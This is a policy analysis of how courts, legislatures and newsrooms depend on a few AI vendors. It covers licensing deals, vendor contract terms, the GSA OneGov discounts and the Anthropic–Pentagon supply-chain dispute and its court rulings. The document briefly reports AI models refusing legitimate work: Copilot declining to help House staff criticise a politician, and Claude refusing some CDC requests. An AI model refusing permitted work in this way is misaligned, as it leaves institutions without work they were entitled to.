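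Large publishers built some of their own tools, while smaller ones mostly bought them because they could not afford the computing power or compete for engineers. Simon warned of lock-in, in which the cost of leaving a supplier keeps the customer tied to it and exposed to price rises. Interviewees acknowledged a growing dependence but disagreed about how much it mattered. Simon recruited staff who worked on or with AI, mostly at well-known national outlets, and left out local newspapers. Local papers have less money and fewer engineers, so they could well be more dependent.

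AI companies also pay publishers. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, the Guardian and the Washington Post, which together cover at least eight of the newsrooms in Simon's study. Press reports in 2024 valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products. A publisher paid partly in credits depends on the same company for both income and tools. Grants, such as Google's to African and Middle Eastern outlets, can create similar dependence on a smaller scale.

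In the model of the cautious editor, licensing income adds to what a newspaper could lose by publishing a hostile story. A multi-year contract also offers some protection, because the vendor can't easily stop paying partway through, so the pressure should be greatest as renewal approaches. There is little evidence so far that the money has prevented critical coverage. The Washington Post published its critical report on chatbots in Congress more than a year after signing with OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and later licensed its journalism to Amazon. But these are large newspapers and prominent stories, where editors are least likely to soften coverage.

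### How few companies supply the models

Four companies account for roughly 87 per cent of the AI use reported by the federal judges, counting each judge once for every tool he or she has used. Of the 151 cases of use, Thomson Reuters accounts for 66, OpenAI for 32, and Microsoft and Google for 17 each. Thomson Reuters also accounts for 24 of the 38 cases of weekly or daily use, or 63 per cent. The numbers are small, and the shares would be different for state courts, where ChatGPT seems to dominate.

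Thomson Reuters has received much less attention than OpenAI in debates about AI and the courts, but it also has interests at stake. It sued a start-up, Ross Intelligence, in federal court for copying material from its Westlaw research service to build a rival AI tool. A federal judge who researches AI and copyright law on Westlaw is therefore using the product of a company with a direct stake in how courts interpret that law.

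Congress has approved products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and, in the House, Anthropic. The British and Danish parliaments use Microsoft's Copilot, and the newsrooms in Simon's study relied on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. When these sources name the AI product in use, it usually comes from one of six companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic or Thomson Reuters. This is a rough estimate based heavily on American and British evidence.

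There are probably fewer independent suppliers than brands, since one company's product often runs on another's model or cloud. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. NCSC's *AI sandbox*, where judges can practise, offers a tool based on ChatGPT inside a Microsoft cloud. A court that kept both Copilot and ChatGPT in case it lost one would be less protected than it thought. Five of the six companies are American, and the sixth is Canadian but does much of its business in the United States, so the US government could put pressure on all six.

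### From use to dependence

An adoption rate does not show how important a model is to an institution or how easily the institution could replace it. The UK Parliament paused its Copilot rollout and carried on with its work. About half of the House's licences were idle in August 2026, and most of the federal judges who use AI do so less than once a week. All of them could presumably lose these tools with little disruption.

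The signs of real dependence on AI come from institutions that are short of staff. One judge told the Thomson Reuters Institute, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues", and now uses several AI tools to transcribe hearings and analyse case law. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Without AI, people in this position would have to do the work alone or leave it undone. Court professionals in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey expected AI to save them about three hours a week in 2026 and more than nine within five years. If they are right, losing AI would then leave them with about three times as many extra hours of work as in 2026.

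Only one case in this material involves a loss of access. At the Rome meeting, a parliament reported that a commercial AI model it used had been switched off with little warning. The IPU does not name the parliament or the vendor, or give the reason. The officials concluded that they should map their dependencies and plan for disruption.

An institution that depends heavily on an AI vendor may still scrutinize it as closely as before. Warren, for example, uses ChatGPT and still wants stricter rules for the industry. Surveys are a poor way to learn how common this is, because few judges or editors would admit to going easy on a supplier, and some would not realize they had. Their work would be better evidence. Researchers could compare newspapers' coverage of OpenAI before and after they signed deals with it, and then compare that with coverage over the same period in newspapers that signed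 no deal.

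## What contracts and procurement rules allow

The parliament that told the IPU it had lost its commercial model at short notice may have had no legal grounds for complaint. Vendors usually write the contracts, which give them wide powers to suspend, change or withdraw what they sell. A few very large buyers can impose their own terms. The US government has begun to do so, partly to protect its data and partly to influence how the models answer.

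### What vendors reserve the right to do

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) take precedence over the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict, so they could override a promise that a court's lawyers obtained in that agreement. OpenAI may also remove a "GPT" (a version of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for its own purpose) without notice. A parliamentary library that lost a GPT it had built to answer members' questions about procedure would have to rebuild it elsewhere.

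Other powers appear in a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement and in Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025. The archive ConductAtlas reproduces part of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic also offers to email customers when it changes its usage policy or the list of regions it serves.

| Vendor | What it may do | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remove a custom GPT at any time, for any reason | No notice |
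| OpenAI | End the licence for software installed on the customer's machines | Written notice, and a duty to delete every copy |
| OpenAI | Update the service in a way that materially reduces what it does | An email, then five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice |
| Anthropic | Suspend service if its costs would rise materially or one of its own suppliers cuts it off | No compensation for losses |
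| Anthropic | Change its usage policy or the regions it serves | An email |

Most of these clauses exist for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, can hardly promise to run Claude if the company that hosts it withdraws. But under these clauses, a court that chose its vendor carefully also depends on suppliers it has never dealt with. And a vendor can use any power in the table without showing that the customer did anything wrong.

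Business customers get better privacy terms. OpenAI does not train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise users type, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). But a vendor that promises not to train on prompts may still let its staff read them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns* (Will, 2026) reports that an association of federal contractors told the US government that its members cannot prevent AI providers from "conducting human content review".

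Under OpenAI's terms, the customer's own administrators may also be able to open, share and remove the content of an Enterprise account's users.

### Vendors that cut customers off

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or in other countries it does not serve, wherever the companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to hand over data. The rule depends on ownership alone, so it would cover a newspaper majority-owned by a Chinese firm regardless of what the paper had printed.

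The same month, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not opened the customer's files.

Many people would approve of that decision, which resulted from journalists' work. The decision also shows that a vendor can learn enough from account records to disable selected services for a single unit of a national military. A newspaper or a court has much less bargaining power than a defence ministry.

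Commercial rivalry is another motive for cutting off a customer. According to the anonymous website aihackers, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than a week's notice in June 2025 before cutting off nearly all its direct capacity for some Claude models. Windsurf asked its users to supply their own Claude accounts, a workaround that would be awkward for a court. Two months after cutting off Windsurf, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access.

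Vendors also retire models that customers still want. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It restored the model for paying users within days, after many of them complained.

A court can lose evidence when a vendor retires a model. Suppose a judge uses a model in 2026 to summarise 4,000 pages of filings, and in 2028 the losing side argues on appeal that the summary left out its best evidence. If the court kept the summary, the appeal judges can compare it with the filings. They may also want to know whether the model tends to leave out such evidence. An expert could test this by swapping the parties' names and running the model again, but only if it is still available.

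That test needs the same weights, system prompt and settings. It also takes many runs, because a model's output is partly random and may differ each time. Once the vendor has retired the model, only the vendor, which may be a party to the case, can run the test, and only if it has kept the weights.

### The one-dollar deals

Low prices can also create dependence. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, began announcing AI deals under its OneGov programme. It offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), then offered Claude at the same price, for up to a year, to the executive, Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

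GSA argued that the deals let agencies try new tools before committing to a long purchase. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, objected that the real costs come later, when staff have organised their work around a product and the buyer has lost its bargaining power. She expects habit to tie agencies to a vendor more than technology does. At a webinar in August 2026, she said she would weep if someone made her destroy her own Claude account, with all her projects in it.

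The original deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. All three vendors kept selling to the government at a discount, on these terms:

| Vendor | 2025 price per agency | When it ends | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 30 September 2026 | No licence fee and half-price usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40 per cent off usage |
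| Google | $0.47 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |

*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the terms for Anthropic, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) gives those for Google. Google's previous extension had expired three days before Will's report, so its customers briefly could not be sure what they would pay next.

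The clearest sign of dependence came in October 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would keep buying Claude without an open competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Its staff had been able to use Claude for about ten months. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, but it had defined one of those needs as the continuity of its existing Claude service. The others included chat, drafting and summaries, which many products offer. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence.

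The department's own experience weakens its argument, because one of its agencies was able to switch vendors when it had to. Earlier in 2026 the Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot from Claude to Gemini because of a government ban on Anthropic, which a judge later ruled unlawful (Alder (2026), in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). The planned award would last six months, according to FedScoop, and the department intends to hold a competition among several suppliers afterwards.

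A court or a congressional office could get into the same position as the health department, which is not mainly an overseer of AI companies. The new prices add another difficulty because customers now pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. A committee that runs 100,000 pages of a company's emails through a model pays far more than one that asks for a summary of the company's testimony. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits because costs can grow quickly, but those limits could take effect in the middle of a large investigation, when the model is most useful.

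If list prices don't change, the same work will cost twice as much when OpenAI's discount ends. OpenAI could also bring back its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, or $1.08 million a year for 6,000 users. The discount expires on 31 December 2028, three days before a new Congress convenes. Congressional offices that use ChatGPT under the deal would therefore face a renewal in the same months that Congress may be debating AI law.

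### Buying a model that fits the government's views

A government can influence a model's answers by making its preferences a condition of sale. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". His budget office issued guidance in December on putting the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration gave the official reason in August 2025, saying that federal agencies should buy AI that puts truth and accuracy ahead of ideological agendas.

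Few people would object to that aim, but deciding what counts as ideology is difficult. GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would require a model to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". It would also bar the model from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and the clause's only examples of dogma are ideas that the administration opposed.

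The draft also let the government enforce the rule by testing models with its own secret benchmarks and suspending a model until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government cancelled a contract because a model broke the principles, the vendor would pay the reasonable costs of removing the model. Vendors would have to carry out, as far as possible, any AI directives that the budget office issued during the contract. A president could therefore have changed the requirements for a model after agencies bought it.

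Contractors replied that they could not guarantee a model's neutrality, especially if another company had built it. Tillipman considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops most references to the principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA also capped a vendor's liability for removal costs at 25 per cent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

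The government keeps some of its original power. It may test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may now suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could label any content they dislike as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did. Will (2026) quotes both in *‘Hallelujah’*. The president's order also remains in force.

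These conditions can apply to the institutions that oversee the president. According to GSA (2026), the new OpenAI deal is open to Congress and the courts and includes GSA's AI terms. A committee investigating how the administration dismantled diversity programmes could be using a model sold on terms that the administration wrote. Under the 2025 Claude deal, Congress and the courts instead had to buy through their own contracts, but on the terms GSA had negotiated.

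Newspapers buy separately, and the conditions might never affect them. GSA's draft provided for tests of the model as configured for government users, so a vendor could comply by writing a system prompt for those users. But if the vendor instead trained one model to satisfy the government and sold it to everyone, newspapers would also get a model trained to the government's preferences.

### "Any lawful purpose"

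The March draft would also have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would have barred the model from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, a law-firm analysis on JD Supra, notes that the draft would have overridden vendors' commercial licences, even where the contractor was using another company's model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expressed "grave concerns" about the licence in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

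Such a licence would help an overseer. It might remove restrictions like Copilot's refusal to help House staff criticise a politician, and an irrevocable licence would make it much harder for a vendor to cut off a committee in the middle of an inquiry. But it would give the same freedom to the agencies that the committee oversees. Much government surveillance is lawful, or remains so until a court rules otherwise, and a vendor's usage policy may be the only obstacle to it in the meantime. A licence limited to the work of Congress and the courts could have given them most of the benefit.

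The draft would also have done little about refusals that come from training, because it did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. In its June redraft, GSA retreated from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

### What a better contract can achieve

GSA's drafts contain many of the protections that an overseer would want, and they show how far a contract can go against each danger.

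Contracts with several vendors guard against a cut-off only if staff can move their work between them. The health department had other chatbots to choose from and still asked for continuity. The March draft would have required tools to export prompts, past conversations and uploaded documents in open formats that another system could read. This is the most useful kind of transition duty because it shortens the switch, though staff would still have to rewrite instructions they had tuned to one model.

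A notice period can give a customer little protection when changing vendors takes much longer than the notice. The editor whose desk needs 26 weeks to switch stands to lose 40 staff hours a week during that time. With 30 days' notice, the desk can do about four weeks of the switch while the old model still works, which reduces the possible loss from 1,040 hours to 880. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is 88 hours. The editor values the full story at only 60 hours more than the mild one, and so still softens the story. The notice would have to exceed 11 weeks to change that decision.

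A fixed model version protects against silent changes and lets a court repeat a test. GSA's draft required vendors only to make a reasonable effort to offer a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. That gives an office time to compare the two, but it doesn't help in an appeal two years later. A court could ask the vendor to keep the retired weights and run them on a judge's order. Even if the vendor doesn't agree, the court can keep its own record of each prompt, answer and version number.

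Under the final clause, a vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful, but the vendor decides whether a change qualifies. The customer's right to test the live system is a stronger protection because it does not rely on the vendor's judgement. A parliament could use this right to check each month whether the model still suggests hard questions about its maker. The right is more dangerous when the executive holds it over a model that parliament uses, because the executive can press for changes that suit it.

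Limits on access and retention address leaks. Under the March draft, the vendor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the vendor had to record each occasion in a log the government could see. The vendor also had to delete the data at the end of the contract and certify the deletion. The draft barred vendors from using the data to inform their own strategy or business decisions. A company that read a congressional committee's draft questions to prepare its chief executive for a hearing would have broken this rule, but the committee would have had trouble proving it unless the log was complete.

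GSA's final AI contract clause defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A vendor might make such an inference without reading the prompts, for example by noticing that a committee's staff had tripled their use of the model in the week before a hearing. The clause also covers document tools with a built-in model, whereas GSA's June redraft would have exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. The final clause prevails over the vendor's conflicting terms.

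Few overseers have GSA's bargaining power. State and local courts can buy ChatGPT under the new OneGov deal, which extends GSA's AI terms to them. A local newspaper cannot use the deal and will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms unless it can join with other papers to negotiate.

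## Two cases in which government action disrupted a supplier

A contract gives a court or newspaper little protection when a government puts pressure on its vendor. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account as a result of US sanctions aimed at the court. In 2026, the US president targeted a vendor, ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. This order affected Congress and the courts only indirectly.

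### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 by ordering sanctions, which his administration applied first to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not supply a sanctioned person with goods or services, including software.

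In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. He had also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain. Lawyers had warned the court's American employees that they risked arrest if they went home to visit their families.

Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are compatible, because the official could have lost his email without the court losing its service. In that statement, Microsoft did not specify whether the company or the court's administrators switched off the account.

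Even by Microsoft's account, a government that objected to a court's investigation had made an American supplier's product unavailable to the person leading it. This is an example of the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described. The US government had jurisdiction over Microsoft and could legally compel it to act, so Microsoft's view of the investigation hardly mattered. Sanctions on the whole court could have cut off everyone who worked there.

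The case concerns email, but a court that uses Microsoft's Copilot would face the same risk. Copilot comes with the account, so a judge who lost the account would also lose Copilot and any files stored in the account.

In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a suite of open-source programs for email, documents and video calls put together by a company that the German government owns. An institution can run openDesk on its own servers or choose a European host. It is unclear how many of the court's staff have switched since then, so the case is evidence only that the court decided to leave Microsoft.

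### From a contract term to a ban

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented because it led to two lawsuits. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side contested.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection to these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

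That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

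On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

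Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

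Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have cut newsrooms off from Claude. Amazon and Google offer Claude through their cloud services and also sell services to the military. If they had obeyed the ban as written, a newspaper that used Claude through either company would have lost access, even if it had no dealings with the government. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and several law firms had told clients that defence contractors might want to reconsider their dealings with the company.

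### Who lost access

Thirteen civilian agencies took steps to remove Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked it on the day of Trump's post. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to take Claude off an internal website.

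The health department told staff on 2 March to work out where they depended on Claude and what could replace it. This might have been easier to do before the ban. Seven months later, the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs.

Administrators at all these agencies, not Anthropic, cut off access to Claude on orders from higher officials. A contract that barred Anthropic from suspending service would therefore not have helped the staff who lost access. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the talks failed.

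Trump's order was addressed to federal agencies, and a president cannot ordinarily tell Congress or the courts which software to use. They were affected when GSA removed Claude from its purchasing programme, including the 2025 deal open to all three branches. A court that wanted Claude would have lost the discount and the ready-made terms, but it could still have gone to Anthropic directly.

The House kept Claude, and its staff were still using it in August 2026. The Senate's administrators left Claude off the list of chatbots they approved in March. The timing suggests that the ban may have influenced them, but they have given no public reason. They may have preferred vendors the Senate already used, or they may not have finished a security review of Claude.

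Federal judges had little to lose, since only one respondent to Jaitley and colleagues' survey of them had ever used Claude at work. A similar order against OpenAI would have affected many more judges. For the legislative and judicial users Anthropic's deal was meant to serve, the only clear loss is a convenient way to buy Claude. No newsroom is known to have lost access to Claude because of the ban.

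### The injunction and the return of Claude

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a disputed measure while a case continues. She wrote that if "the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command," the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

The injunction put the parties back where they had been before the ban. It did not require the Pentagon or any other agency to buy Claude, and agencies could still switch vendors by lawful means. GSA's deal with Anthropic resumed.

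If the editor's desk in the earlier example had gone without its model for these four weeks, it would have lost about 160 staff hours instead of 1,040. A fast court can greatly reduce the harm from a cut-off. But nobody could have known on 27 February that this one would be so short, so an editor deciding that week whether to publish a story about the government would still have had to consider that it might be permanent.

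Some customers, such as the Food and Drug Administration, had already begun moving to other models. Lin's order could lift the ban but could not make customers switch back or trust that the supply would last.

Claude's return also depended on Anthropic being willing and able to sue. It estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it could afford to contest them. A small vendor might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and most of its customers would have had no say.

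### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results without directly overruling each other. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) identified the laws as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Congress passed the first to protect sensitive defence systems from sabotage. The second comes from a broader 2018 act on supply chain security, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions made under it.

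| Question | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the court apply? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No; a later chance to respond was enough |
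| What happened to the label? | The court struck it down | The court left it in place |

In California, Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum, had treated the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the security risk. Michael was also negotiating with Anthropic, and two days after the date on the memorandum, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

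Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the defence secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed milder measures. Congress had given itself a role in checking such decisions, but the Pentagon withheld the explanation its committees needed to do so.

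At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin considered it settled that it would, because the Constitution protects criticism of the government. Her reasoning would help a vendor that lost government work for publicly defending a newspaper, but the vendor would have to prove why the government acted, and few officials leave evidence as clear as Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

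Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five agencies on a separate claim because their steps against Claude were only provisional.

The D.C. Circuit had already declined, on 8 April, to suspend the other label. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the same panel upheld the label by two votes to one.

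Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning about the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

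On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation. The majority also found that any lack of notice had done no harm, since Anthropic later presented its arguments to Hegseth and did not change his mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as sabotage, she concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

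CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern. It has an interest in protecting vendors, but the breadth of the majority's definition is a problem. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition could apply to almost any vendor. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. But a model that refuses a task during a military operation could get people killed, and judges have good reason to be cautious about second-guessing the Pentagon on that.

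The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which were much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract term.

Oversight institutions have a stake in which restrictions a vendor can keep without losing business. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans, for example, protects reporters and their sources, among others. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a vendor that insists on such a ban can lose its defence business even if it acts openly and in good faith, and other vendors will know this when the Pentagon next offers them a contract.

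Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

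For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's access to the rest of the government.

### What isolation protects

The litigation also produced unusually good evidence about isolated deployment. Once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The contract banned mass surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

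This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, and the Pentagon at first contradicted it. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but he dropped the claim in a second statement a week later. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The Pentagon probably had as much motive as any customer to find a hidden way to shut off Claude, but no independent expert searched for one on the court's behalf.

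A court or parliament that could afford the same arrangement would therefore be well protected against a vendor that wanted to read its questions or cut it off overnight. But a vendor that cannot see prompts may still learn what a customer is doing from the people who run the system. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny, in its account of the September ruling, says press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. How the executive learned of Claude's role is unclear.

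Isolating a model also does not remove what the vendor has trained into it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and a parliament that installed the same model would get the same refusals. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had meant any harm.

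The D.C. Circuit majority responded to Anthropic's evidence by pointing to later versions, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. This point is fair and compatible with the finding that Anthropic had no control over the models already installed.

The customer can test a new version before installing it, or decline to install it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new Claude model with prompts that resembled real tasks. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a deliberate change. But her finding concerned one set of measures and the evidence before her, so it does not prove that tests can catch every subtle alteration. A small court would also struggle to test a model as thoroughly as the Pentagon can.

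How quickly an old model becomes a problem depends on the work. An army faces opponents who may have newer systems. A court that summarises filings can often use an old model for longer, and may prefer to, because a fixed version makes its work easier to check on appeal. An investigative desk may need newer capabilities sooner, especially if the companies it investigates already have them.

If the editor's desk had an isolated copy of its model and the vendor refused to supply new versions, the desk could keep using the old one during the six months it needed to switch. Assuming the new versions would have saved four more hours a week, the desk would lose 4 × 26 = 104 hours, compared with 1,040 if it had lost a rented model. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected loss is about 10 hours, so the editor would publish the full story.

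This works only if the licence lets the desk keep its copy, and OpenAI's terms for installed software do not guarantee that. An institution that pays for isolation should also negotiate the right to keep running the model after a dispute.

Isolation gives no protection against the institution's own superiors. The Pentagon controlled its copies of Claude and ordered their removal.

### Has a vendor punished an overseer for scrutinizing it?

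Neither case shows a vendor acting against an overseer that was investigating it. The International Criminal Court was investigating the conduct of a war, and Microsoft was responding to American law. Anthropic was resisting a government customer and wanted to keep selling to the agencies that lost access to Claude.

The cases show that a government can disrupt access by penalising either the user or the supplier. Penalising the user threatens an overseer more directly, because the government can target the person whose work it dislikes. The Anthropic case also shows that a vendor can win at least a partial reprieve in court within weeks. But two American cases, both under the same president, are weak evidence of how often governments disrupt access in these ways.

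There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI vendor cutting off a court, legislature or news organisation for scrutinising it. The closest examples come from social media. In December 2022, Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered its owner, Elon Musk. Musk accused them of endangering his family by sharing information about the location of his jet. Twitter restored most of the accounts within days. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its rules on collecting data.

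In both examples the company said its critics had broken a rule. An AI vendor could do the same, because its usage policy is broad and the vendor decides how to apply it. The journalists and researchers noticed the suspensions at once and made them public. A newspaper that lost access to its AI model after a critical story would probably also go public, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that vendors rarely retaliate in this way. It is much weaker evidence that leaks or slanted answers are rare, because an overseer might never notice them.

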